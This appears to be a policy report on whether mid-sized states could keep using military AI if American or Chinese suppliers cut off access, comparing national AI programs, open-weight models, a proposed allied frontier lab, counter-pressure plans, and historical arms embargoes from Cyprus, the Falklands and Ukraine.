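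Even that chip would depend on foreign companies. Rapidus licenses its process from IBM and prints its circuits with ASML's machines. High-bandwidth memory comes from the South Korean companies and the American firm Micron, which has a factory in Hiroshima. Rapidus also has to persuade customers to trust a manufacturer that has never produced chips in volume. Japanese officials could reasonably answer that they are not aiming for total self-sufficiency. Japanese companies make most of the world's supply of several chemicals that chipmakers need, so a supplier that cut Japan off would risk losing access to those chemicals.

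The industry ministry's GENIAC program, which began in 2024, pays part of the computing bill of selected model developers. Preferred Networks, NTT and SoftBank all train Japanese models, and a public research institute runs ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia H200s. The label "domestic" can mislead. In March 2026 Rakuten, a retail and internet company, released what it called Japan's largest high-performance model, with about 700 billion parameters and GENIAC support. Users who inspected the published files soon reported that it was built on a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. This does not affect the consent test, since Rakuten holds the weights, but it matters for renewal because Rakuten may not have been able to train the underlying model itself.

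Japan's defense ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, with seven priority uses that include detecting targets and supporting commanders' decisions. There is no public evidence of a domestic language model at the center of Japanese military planning, and the alliance with the United States may explain why. The United States is bound by treaty to help defend Japan and stations troops there. Japan would fight almost any war its planners expect, above all one with China over Taiwan, alongside the United States, which would then have strong reason to keep supplying it with AI.

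Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* is more pessimistic, arguing that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually narrow the choices of Japan, South Korea and Europe, in defense as elsewhere, while their formal sovereignty looks intact. This suggests that forecasters should also consider cases short of an open break with Washington. For example, American leaders might stay out of a crisis over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and press Tokyo to back down. Japan would then need AI systems that work without American help against China, the world's second AI power, and its present program would not provide them.

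### South Korea, Britain, Canada and the European Union

South Korea runs its program as an elimination contest. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build a national model from scratch, with reviews every six months and prizes of chips, data and money. In January 2026 it dropped two. One, the internet company Naver, lost partly because its entry used a component of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judges were therefore testing independence as well as quality.

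SK Telecom published unusually full details of A.X K1, summarized by CNAS, that show how far such a model is from the frontier. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴, operations. An estimate based on the hardware is higher. The company used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days, and at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak they could have performed 5 to 8 × 10²⁴ operations. These estimates are 13 to 50 times smaller than 10²⁶ operations.

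Anyone may download A.X K1 and run it, so the South Korean army needs no one's permission to use it. South Korea is also the only state in this section that already makes much of the hardware. SK Hynix and Samsung lead the world in high-bandwidth memory, Samsung fabricates advanced processors, and the startup Rebellions, a partner in SK Telecom's team, designs AI chips. But SK Telecom still trained A.X K1 on Nvidia chips, and the 260,000 Nvidia chips that the government and large companies announced in October 2025 will deepen that reliance. South Korea's military independence is also limited in a way unrelated to AI, because under present arrangements an American general would command most of its forces in a major war. The government wants to change this by 2030.

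Britain has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, which mainly invests in British companies and gives them computing power. Its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and has been fully open since July 2025. CNAS counts Britain among a handful of jurisdictions with working programs for computing, models and data. But Britain has no frontier developer that it could give orders to without American involvement. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, but it is American-owned, and its models run mostly in American data centers. Britain's armed forces use Palantir's software and largely American cloud suppliers. The armed forces could run downloaded model weights on Isambard-AI, which belongs to a university and serves researchers, but nothing public suggests that they have prepared to do so.

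Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, allocates C$2 billion: up to C$700 million for commercial data centers, C$1 billion for public computing and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for access. Yew and colleagues note that the strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the only way to keep Canada competitive. Its best-known beneficiary is Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own models for businesses and governments. The government awarded Cohere up to C$240 million toward computing capacity at a new Canadian data center, which the American company CoreWeave operates. If Washington ordered CoreWeave to stop serving a Canadian military customer, Canada would still have a domestic model and a data center on its territory, but it would need another operator to run the machines.

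The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each and hopes to raise €20 billion for them. None is operating. Together, the five would have fewer chips than OpenAI had H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The largest public AI machine in the Union today is Germany's JUPITER, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Other projects are much smaller, such as a Spanish center for health research with a budget of $97 million. The Union has no army of its own, so a gigafactory would add to military independence only if its host government could direct its use in a war. Partners in several countries would own and finance it, which could make that harder.

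### Two attempts to compare countries

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), updated in August, lists 184 projects in 67 countries. To be included, a project must have a formal government document behind it, a real public contribution and a stated national purpose, and it must date from December 2022 or later. If its budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Chips must be in the country or region. The index excludes the United States and China, and government contracts that merely buy a finished AI service.

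These programs rely heavily on American firms. More than three-fifths of the projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent within months. CNAS treats this as a trend, but that group can include projects that have foreign suppliers and don't disclose them.

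The number of AI projects a state has is a poor guide to its military independence. The University of Cape Town's computing center, with a grant of about $4.2 million, counts as one project, and so does Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. Oracle, an American company, operates the Abu Dhabi cloud and could be ordered to close it. India ranks first by number of projects, with 11, but the Emirates and Japan are far ahead of it by money. CNAS warns that its money totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and sums already spent, so they do not show how much capacity exists.

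CNAS gives an example of a domestic model that is useful without being at the frontier. Switzerland trained a model called Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, a task on which it outperformed one of Meta's newer Llama models. Armies also translate and summarize a great deal of confidential text, so a modest domestic model could remain useful to them long after a supplier cut off access.

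The other comparison looks at supply chains. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) summarizes a report by Mulani and Joshua Brause that profiles 12 countries and blocs in six areas: energy, computing power, chips, data, models and critical minerals. The report assesses each one's autonomy, meaning control over AI capabilities, and resilience, meaning the ability to maintain them through shocks. Autonomy is similar to the consent and opposition tests, and resilience is similar to the endurance test, which makes this the closest published framework to the four tests.

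| Group in *Visions of Sovereign AI* | Members |
|---|---|
| Fully sovereign | United States, China |
| Partially sovereign | South Korea, Japan, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Beginning to reduce dependence | European Union, United Kingdom |
| Largely dependent | Israel, Singapore, Australia |

Some of these placements look odd from a military point of view. The Netherlands ranks high because of ASML, which gives the Dutch government bargaining power, but an EUV machine cannot run a model or plan an operation. Saudi Arabia ranks above Britain and the EU, although its largest planned data centers would depend on American chips and, in some cases, American operators. Israel is in the bottom group despite having one of the most capable armed forces of the twelve. The ranking also leaves out India and Canada and covers France only as part of the EU, although France is the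 one European state with both a disconnected military AI system and a national developer.

Mulani calls what both the United States and China sell "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty," meaning AI capability on terms that keep the buyer inside the seller's ecosystem. The phrase fits most of the projects that CNAS lists. Neither measure covers what a government could still do if its supplier objected, because neither was designed to.

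### The six states against the four tests

The table applies the tests to the best system that each government could direct today. In every case, this is a domestic or open-weight model running on chips inside the country. The table leaves out hosted American models, with which all six governments would fail the opposition test. Georgetown University's CSET argues that policymakers need a vocabulary for partial sovereignty, so several entries are marked as partial.

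| State | Consent | Opposition | Endurance | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Pass. Mistral's models run on the ministry's own infrastructure. | Pass. Asgard is disconnected, and cleared French staff maintain it. | Probably years against an opponent without frontier AI, much less against a producer state. | Partial. Mistral can train new models, but only on foreign chips. |
| India | Pass. Indian developers hold the weights of their models. | Probable pass. The chips are in India, but private firms own most of them. | Doubtful. China is a likely opponent and could also supply Pakistan. | Fail for chips. Partial for models, which are small. |
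| Japan | Pass. A public institute owns a machine that can run Japanese models. | Probable pass for that machine. Its military use is undocumented. | Short against China without American help. | Fail today. Partial if Rapidus succeeds. |
| South Korea | Pass. Anyone may run A.X K1. | Probable pass for the model. Wartime command is a separate limit. | Probably years against North Korea, unless China supplies it. | Partial, and the strongest of the six. It makes memory and some processors but needs foreign machines and designs. |
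| Britain | Pass for open-weight models on public machines. | Uncertain. Its main military software and clouds are American. | Doubtful in a long war, with few chips under public control. | Fail. It has no advanced chip factory and no frontier developer under British ownership. |
| Canada | Pass if Cohere hands over its weights, or with open-weight models. | Doubtful. An American company runs the main subsidized site. | Doubtful. Little of the planned public capacity exists yet. | Fail for chips. Partial for models, through Cohere. |

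Documents or published technical details support the French entries for consent and opposition, the South Korean entry for consent, and the finding that France, India, Britain and Canada cannot make their own advanced AI chips. The rest are judgments. The opposition entries for India, Japan and South Korea assume that the government would take control of civilian chips quickly and that local staff would cooperate, which nobody has tried. France's pass assumes Nvidia's chips contain no hidden lock. The endurance column is the least certain, because it depends on the opponent and on who supplies the opponent. For example, if China gave Russia its newest models during a war in Europe, the French and British entries would get worse even if nothing changed in France or Britain.

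## Ways to need the supplier less: open-weight models, a shared frontier lab, counter-pressure

Since the June 2026 cut-off, analysts have proposed that states reduce a supplier's power by running open-weight models on their own chips, pooling money to train a shared frontier model, or making sure that the supplier would also lose from a cut-off. A government can already run open-weight models for millions of dollars, while a shared frontier lab would cost hundreds of billions and remains a proposal. Threatening a supplier is easy, but carrying out the threat could be ruinous.

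### Open-weight models

A state that runs downloaded weights on its own chips passes the consent and opposition tests, because the developer cannot take the weights back. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system to run such models for government and critical infrastructure costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language or a priority task costs less than $10 million.

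Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, was the strongest open-weight model that government evaluators had tested by July 2026. Moonshot published its weights under a custom license that lets others run it on their own machines, according to the news site TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Running the model requires much more hardware, and Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 linked AI chips. Britain's Isambard-AI has enough chips for about 85 such groups, and a ministry with a few hundred chips could run several copies.

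Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32 percent on a benchmark of writing attack code for 41 known software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which the leading models achieved on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

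The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in about 15 percent of ten-attempt trials. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, it would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, while the leading models would need two or three. Real defenders would probably notice some of the failures.

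The American models ran without the safeguards that a foreign army with an ordinary account would face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The weaker Chinese model may therefore be more useful to that army for offensive operations than the American one it can get, though the evaluators did not make that comparison.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months across all kinds of tasks since January 2026. The gap on its capability index is about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on cyber tasks, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

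A company that uses a slightly older model loses some efficiency until the next release. An army may not have time to catch up, since a war can end within four months and an opponent with a newer model could find weaknesses in the army's networks first. But Epoch AI measures the lag against closed frontier models, which most states' likely opponents do not control either. Two neighbors that both download Kimi K3 have the same model. An open-weight model can therefore make a state independent without making its AI decisive, and any advantage would come from having more chips or using the model better.

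#### Whether the releases will continue

The best open-weight models are Chinese. Their developers may know the models' weaknesses better than the states that run them do, which matters to countries such as India and Japan that might have to fight China. A state that relies on new Chinese releases to keep its models up to date also depends on Beijing's permission.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a license to export a model's weights if the model passed 10²⁶ training operations, passed 2 trillion parameters, or placed in the world's top ten on a public ranking. ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model that had reached 10²⁶ operations, but Kimi K3 and three others had passed 2 trillion parameters. Weights that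 are already public would stay exempt. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, in which the parameter threshold applies only to models trained on data that China classes as important.

The draft does not amount to a ban on open-weight models. The Straits Times reports that the government promised simpler procedures, including automatic licenses, for exports involving open-source AI. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to state-linked media, the two companies had clearance to offer their models abroad. In a July speech, President Xi had called for openness, but also for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

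Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models.

Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the Chinese draft leaves online access to models unrestricted. Foreign customers could therefore freely use access that a supplier can end at any time, while access that it cannot end would require a license.

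Washington might restrict Chinese models too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite July reports that US officials were considering it. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, along with enough chips to run them, because a download site can close as easily as an online service.

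If new releases stopped, a state that was four months behind would be 22 months behind a year and a half later, unless it could improve its stored copy of the model.

### A shared frontier lab

In *The Moonshot* (June 2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes what it would cost a group of allies to build their own frontier model. He argues that such a project makes sense if the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States cannot be relied on to share them. Leicht had doubted both conditions but thinks the evidence for them is growing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published at Oxford, had already made a case for pooling resources, arguing that mid-sized economies could not overcome the barriers through national efforts alone.

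Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the likely founders. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Governments would fund a company run like today's leading labs and could not withdraw their contributions early, which would make it costly for them to accept a better offer from Washington.

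He estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit public opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Rented computing capacity until the data centers open | $25 billion |
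| Buying existing AI companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Electricity, generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht warns that his computing figures could be off by a lot. He estimates that data centers for 3 million chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, or less than 2 kilowatts per chip. Based on recent projects in Saudi Arabia and Israel, they would need 2.25 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, or 6.8 to 9.3 gigawatts in total. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs almost $40 billion, which would put the total cost between $270 billion and $370 billion. Leicht's cost estimate is at the lower end of that range.

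In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. By that estimate, a project that started in December 2026 instead of June would cost about $600 billion.

No existing national program is close to this size. At $125 billion a year, the project would spend as much every four days as India's AI mission plans to spend in five years. The €20 billion that the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories would cover about two months. But the EU, Canada and Australia together produce about $24 trillion a year, so the project would take roughly half a percent of their output. Brookings expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, more than Leicht's coalition would spend in four years.

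Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny civilian GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's revived GLONASS together cost tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of Leicht's figure. AI models also become obsolete faster than navigation satellites, so the allies would have to keep paying after their first successful model.

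#### Whether Washington would allow it

The project would need American chips, and the US government could refuse to license them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield." If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would restrict exports of ASML's EUV lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Nvidia needs these supplies more directly than the government does, so he hopes it would lobby for the chip sales. He concedes this is a very risky bet.

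The lab would also depend on American AI agents to write its software until it had good ones of its own, and their developers could refuse to provide them. Publishing the finished model for anyone to use would provoke more resistance, since American companies would have only a few months to sell an exclusive product before a free rival appeared. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he doubted Washington would accept that.

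Leicht does not expect governments to take on the project. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls his essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it makes a case for doing nothing. Leicht also rejects cheaper versions. He argues that if Washington restricts access to frontier models, a model a few months behind would be of little use, and if it doesn't, allies might as well import the best model.

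This argument is weaker for war than for the economy. A government may need AI for a war that its supplier opposes, against an opponent that has no frontier model either. A second-rank model under its own control could be enough, whereas the supplier might cut off access to an imported frontier model on the first day.

#### Who would command its military use

Leicht does not say who would decide whether the model could be used in war. He compares the lab to a defense contractor. Each member would appoint a senior official, whom he calls a czar, to represent it in dealings with the lab. The number of independent actors would depend on how the members shared the weights.

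If every member ran a copy of the model on its own chips, each could use it without asking the others. The 27 EU states, Canada and Australia could then count as 29 independent actors, though few of them have enough chips today. Each would still depend on the shared lab for improvements, and a state that left the coalition would keep its copy but stop receiving them.

If members had to agree before any military use, the coalition would add at most one independent military actor. A member under attack might have to wait for approval from a government on another continent. If the model ran only in a few host countries, those governments could block the others from using it, and the others would have exchanged an American supplier for a European or Australian one. Small members would therefore have good reason to demand their own copies before contributing, but every extra copy would make the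 model easier to steal.

### Counter-pressure

The Taiwanese, Korean, Dutch and Japanese suppliers behind American AI could cut off the United States too. Existing American data centers would keep working, but computing capacity would grow much more slowly. If capacity otherwise doubled every nine months, a complete halt in deliveries would leave American companies with half the capacity they would have had after nine months, and about 40 percent after a year (2^(−12/9)). A ban on new ASML machines alone would take longer to have an effect, because factories could keep making chips with the machines they already have.

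A developer can close an account in minutes, so in a short war a state would lose its AI long before its own embargo hurt the supplier. The embargo would also deprive the state's companies of their largest customers. The state's power to impose an embargo may not last. Chatham House considers it an open question which companies will hold TSMC's and ASML's current positions in the 2030s.

#### Forethought's plan, premise by premise

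Forethought, a research organization, published a plan in May 2026 for using this dependence. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in data centers under American jurisdiction. Other states would then fall far behind in wealth and military power. The concentration of chips in the United States supports the prediction about location, but forecasters disagree widely about when, or whether, superintelligence will appear.

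The plan's second premise is that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. The allies would continue to supply chips and diplomatic support. In return, their companies would get AI on the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that of the American military. Forethought suggests they also host data centers for American developers and buy large stakes in those developers, so that a cut-off would hurt both sides. Washington needs the chips but has not accepted such a bargain. After the June 2026 cut-off, its allies exported chips as before, and the EU joined Pax Silica without any guarantee of access.

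Forethought argues that allies must be able to turn to China to make the United States bargain. If Washington refused them access, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The allies that could make this threat most powerfully would have the most trouble making it credible. Taiwan makes most leading-edge AI chips but depends on American help against a possible Chinese invasion. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces. The Netherlands has less to fear from China, but American lawmakers already want to restrict ASML's service to Chinese factories. It is also unclear whether Beijing would offer better terms, given its draft export controls. Forethought acknowledges that politicians would not currently consider the idea.

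The plan also considers what happens if the bargain works at first. Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need foreign chips and could end its partners' access. Forethought therefore proposes that allies eventually demand "kill switches" on American data centers, so they could destroy them if Washington broke the agreement. This addresses a real weakness in the bargain, since a promise is hard to enforce once the other side no longer needs anything. But the United States would have to give foreign governments power over some of its most valuable property when it had the least reason to agree.

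The switches could also start a war:

- Destroying data centers on American soil would be an attack on a nuclear power, and Washington might respond with force.
- Each side would have a reason to move first. The United States could try to disable the switches before ending access, and allies that saw this coming could use them while they still worked.
- Allies might misread a cut-off. The June 2026 order was not aimed at them, but it would have looked like a breach of any access agreement.
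- A hostile state could trigger the switches and leave the allies to take the blame.

Forethought also wants allies to keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and to use it as leverage to demand that superintelligence refuse to attack or subjugate other states. Among America's allies, only Britain and France have this ability. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have to hand power permanently to AI to make such a limit binding, and that other governments would struggle to verify the limit. It also acknowledges that strengthening middle-sized states could make wars and reckless competition more likely.

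None of these threats would help a state pass the opposition test. They only make a cut-off less likely, as the US-UK defense agreement does for Trident. A state with a working kill switch and no model of its own could punish a cut-off but would still lose its AI.

### A layered strategy and its limit

In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski recommended combining cheaper measures. They advise governments to have organizations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model at home as a fallback. They also advise that organizations with critical tasks practice switching to it. A cut-off like that of June 2026 would then leave these organizations with weaker AI rather than none. A US government directive of 5 June 2026 similarly tells the country's national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational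 control of their systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that dependent states negotiate for advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and published rules on when access can end. States could share computing centers with their neighbors and spend tens of millions of dollars a year on testing models and training staff. They should not neglect ordinary cybersecurity, because most intrusions still exploit basic failings.

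These measures are not equally useful to armed forces. Only the stored model lets a state pass the opposition test. Negotiated guarantees help only while the supplier honors them. Using suppliers from two producer states would in practice mean one American and one Chinese supplier, which few NATO armies could accept for military planning. The strategy is mainly meant to protect hospitals, banks and public services, and it works better for them.

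Woodward and Rogoyski concede that dependent states cannot realistically keep pace in training frontier models. They cite estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Leicht's total is far higher because he also counts experiments, staff and the data centers that a lab needs to stay at the frontier.

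However, better methods halve the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance about every eight months, a roughly 23-fold reduction over three years. A state with chips and skilled engineers could therefore replace a lost model with one it trained itself, which would be a limited form of renewal. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that such a model would still lag behind the systems an adversary might have. They call this kind of capability "a floor, not parity," and expect the gap at the frontier to widen.

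## Whether states that depend on foreign arms still fight on their own

A state left with only a second-rate model after a cut-off can still go to war. AI is too new to provide much evidence on whether governments do so against a supplier's wishes, but the history of conventional arms provides more. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 with American weapons, Argentina fought Britain in 1982 with French missiles, and Ukraine has relied on American satellite links and intelligence against Russia since 2022. In all three wars a supplier cut off arms or other support, with very different effects.

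### Turkey in Cyprus, 1974

Turkish troops landed in Cyprus on 20 July 1974, five days after a coup organized by Greece's military government. An American envoy had gone to Ankara but failed to prevent the landing. After a second offensive in mid-August, Turkey held more than a third of the island. Much of its equipment was American, and the US Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 barred recipients from using such equipment in offensive acts that violated international law, according to the Byrd Center's *The Turkish Arms Embargo Part I*.

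Congress responded to Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus with an arms embargo, which the U.S. State Department's official history describes as a protest against the Ford administration's perceived tilt toward Turkey. The embargo took effect in February 1975, almost six months after the fighting had ended. Turkey had won with aircraft, ships and tanks it already had, and Congress had no way to take them back.

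The embargo did not get Turkish troops out of Cyprus either, and they are still there. Byrd Center's *Turkish Arms Embargo Part II* reports that by mid-1978 Turkey had let some displaced Greek Cypriots resettle at American urging, and the Senate was moving toward repeal. The resettlement was a small concession after three years of pressure. The embargo also harmed the United States, because in July 1975 Turkey suspended operations at American bases on its territory, including listening posts that monitored the Soviet Union.

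Turkey meanwhile looked for other suppliers, including Britain. *The Political Dilemma of the UK in Arms Supply to Turkey* describes how Britain hesitated because it was both Turkey's ally and a guarantor of Cyprus's independence. A thesis in the US Defense Department's archive, *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978*, concludes that the embargo caused problems at the time but eventually helped Turkey build a strong arms industry and depend less on other countries. One case cannot show how much of that industry Turkey would have built without the embargo. The change was also slow and incomplete, and half a century later the Turkish air force still flies American F-16s.

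In June 1964, ten years before Turkey invaded Cyprus, President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that Turkey could not use American-supplied equipment to intervene there, and that NATO might not defend Turkey if the intervention drew in the Soviet Union. İnönü called off the landing. The threat to withhold protection probably mattered more than the restriction on equipment, and Turkey also had few landing craft. Even so, a supplier can prevent a war by giving a clear warning beforehand, particularly if the buyer also relies on it for defense. But the buyer still has the weapons, and a later government may ignore the same warning.

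American law did not guarantee an embargo either. Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, but the United States did not cut off arms to Indonesia until the 1990s, according to the book *The Turkish Arms Embargo*. The book attributes the embargo on Turkey to an unusual mix of foreign and domestic factors. A government planning a war with American weapons in the 1970s could reasonably have expected to avoid an embargo.

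### Argentina's five missiles, 1982

Argentina was already under an American arms embargo over human rights abuses when it invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. It had instead ordered 14 Super Etendard strike aircraft from France in 1980. Only five had arrived when the war began, along with five AM39 Exocets, missiles that an aircraft can launch at a ship from beyond the range of most of the ship's guns (Operation Corporate's *Dassault-Breguet Super Etendard*).

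France then stopped deliveries, including those under existing contracts, according to an American embassy cable, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *USE Paris telegram 12489 to State Department*. British officials also worried about French technical help. In the Foundation's *MODUK signal to BRITDEFAT Paris*, the Ministry of Defence sought confirmation that the embargo would stop the manufacturer from helping Argentina fit Exocets to its aircraft. Argentina's five missiles might have been useless if it had needed that help, but its own technicians got the missiles working with the aircraft.

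Argentine Exocets hit the destroyer *Sheffield* on 4 May and the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* on 25 May, and both ships sank. *Atlantic Conveyor* was carrying most of the heavy helicopters meant to fly British troops across the main island, so many of the troops had to walk. Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet on 30 May and missed, but the war went on for another 15 days. Argentine crews also fired their navy's ship-launched Exocets from an improvised launcher on land and damaged the destroyer *Glamorgan*, but those missiles also came from existing stocks.

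Five missiles sank two ships. At that rate another ten would have sunk four more, though five is far too small a sample for a confident prediction. A single hit on one of Britain's two aircraft carriers could have changed the war, so Britain and France had good reason to keep Argentina's stock from growing. The Press' *Exocet export blocked* (1982) reported that in late May French officials held back Exocets that a Peruvian ship had come to collect, citing only "technical reasons." France was then checking where its arms exports were really going because of the embargo.

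The French embargo limited the damage Argentina could do, but came too late to stop it from starting the war. It was also short. In November 1982 an Argentine freighter left France with Exocets and five more Super Etendards, according to unnamed officials cited in The Press's *Argentina to get Exocets* (1982). Argentina's main mistake as a buyer was going to war before it had received the other nine aircraft and more missiles. If it had waited, the same embargo would have mattered much less. Suppliers should therefore expect a buyer that plans a war to finish stockpiling first.

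### Ukraine's satellite links and intelligence

Ukraine's experience shows how quickly a supplier can affect fighting that is already under way, but it cannot show whether dependence prevents a state from attacking, because Ukraine did not start its war.

In September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Elon Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people whom Reuters cited in July 2025 (Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025)). Engineers switched off at least a hundred terminals. Brovko's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off* reports that drones and artillery units relying on the terminals lost their links, and that a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. If the report is right, a company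 rather than a government deprived Ukraine of a chance to trap Russian troops, though Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson by 11 November 2022.

The United States suspended both weapons supplies and intelligence sharing to Ukraine in the same week of March 2025, which allows a direct comparison of their effects. Experts thought Ukraine could withstand the weapons halt for at least a few months, but the intelligence halt immediately disrupted its ability to track and target Russian troops, according to the Associated Press article *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* (2025). Ukraine could use the ammunition it had in storage, but it needed a continuing supply of new satellite images.

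Some of the stored weapons also depended on the intelligence. An officer told the Daily Herald that Ukrainian units had stopped receiving target coordinates for HIMARS, the American rocket launchers they had used to force Russia to move its supply depots far behind the front. The units still had launchers and rockets, but these were much less effective without the coordinates.

Accounts differ on what intelligence the United States kept sharing with Ukraine during the pause. American officials told *The New York Times* that the pause affected warnings of Russian drone and missile strikes. Fox News' *U.S. continues to share data to protect Ukrainians against Russian strikes* (2025) cites three sources who said that intelligence on incoming threats would continue, and that only data for offensive strikes and some other kinds had stopped. Ukraine also kept access to other satellite imagery,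 according to a senior official quoted in Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). Britain and France offered to fill gaps, though Britain would not pass on data that came from the United States.

During the pause, Russia advanced quickly in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024. By 12 March Ukraine had lost just over 70 percent of the 514 square miles it held there at its peak. But that peak was 200 days earlier, Ukraine had been losing ground for months, and the pause lasted only about a week. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War warned in the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk* (2025) that "correlation is not causation."

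The political effect of the pause is clearer. The CIA's director had said that President Trump might lift it once Ukraine signaled it was ready for a ceasefire. On 11 March, six days after the pause began, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and intelligence sharing resumed. Russia did not accept the proposal, so Ukraine gave up little by agreeing. Turkey, by contrast, had refused to withdraw from Cyprus through more than three years of embargo, but it had already won its war, while Ukraine was fighting a stronger enemy and had lost access to both weapons and intelligence.

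#### The Starshield limits of late 2026

The Starshield restrictions of October 2026 lasted much longer than first reports suggested. Terminals on moving drones began disconnecting on 14 October at about 160 km/h, and in some cases at around 72 km/h, according to Mediasat's *Starshield works again in Ukraine, but who restricted it is unclear* (2026). Ten days later, Ukraine measured stable connections above 400 km/h. On 10 November, drone units began reporting the 160 km/h cap again.

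By late November the Starshield speed cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to two military sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Ukraine's Defense Ministry reported the same boundary. Whoever set the cap had therefore made it hard for Ukraine to strike Russian supply lines, while leaving service intact over the land Ukraine still holds.

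Slow drones are easier to shoot down, and slow interceptors have little chance of catching Russia's jet-powered drones. A pilot quoted in *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by Mint, described "a gradual loss of efficiency," with more drones needed for each target. Short-range drones were unaffected because they use radio or fiber-optic cable, and troops could still use Starlink to communicate from fixed positions.

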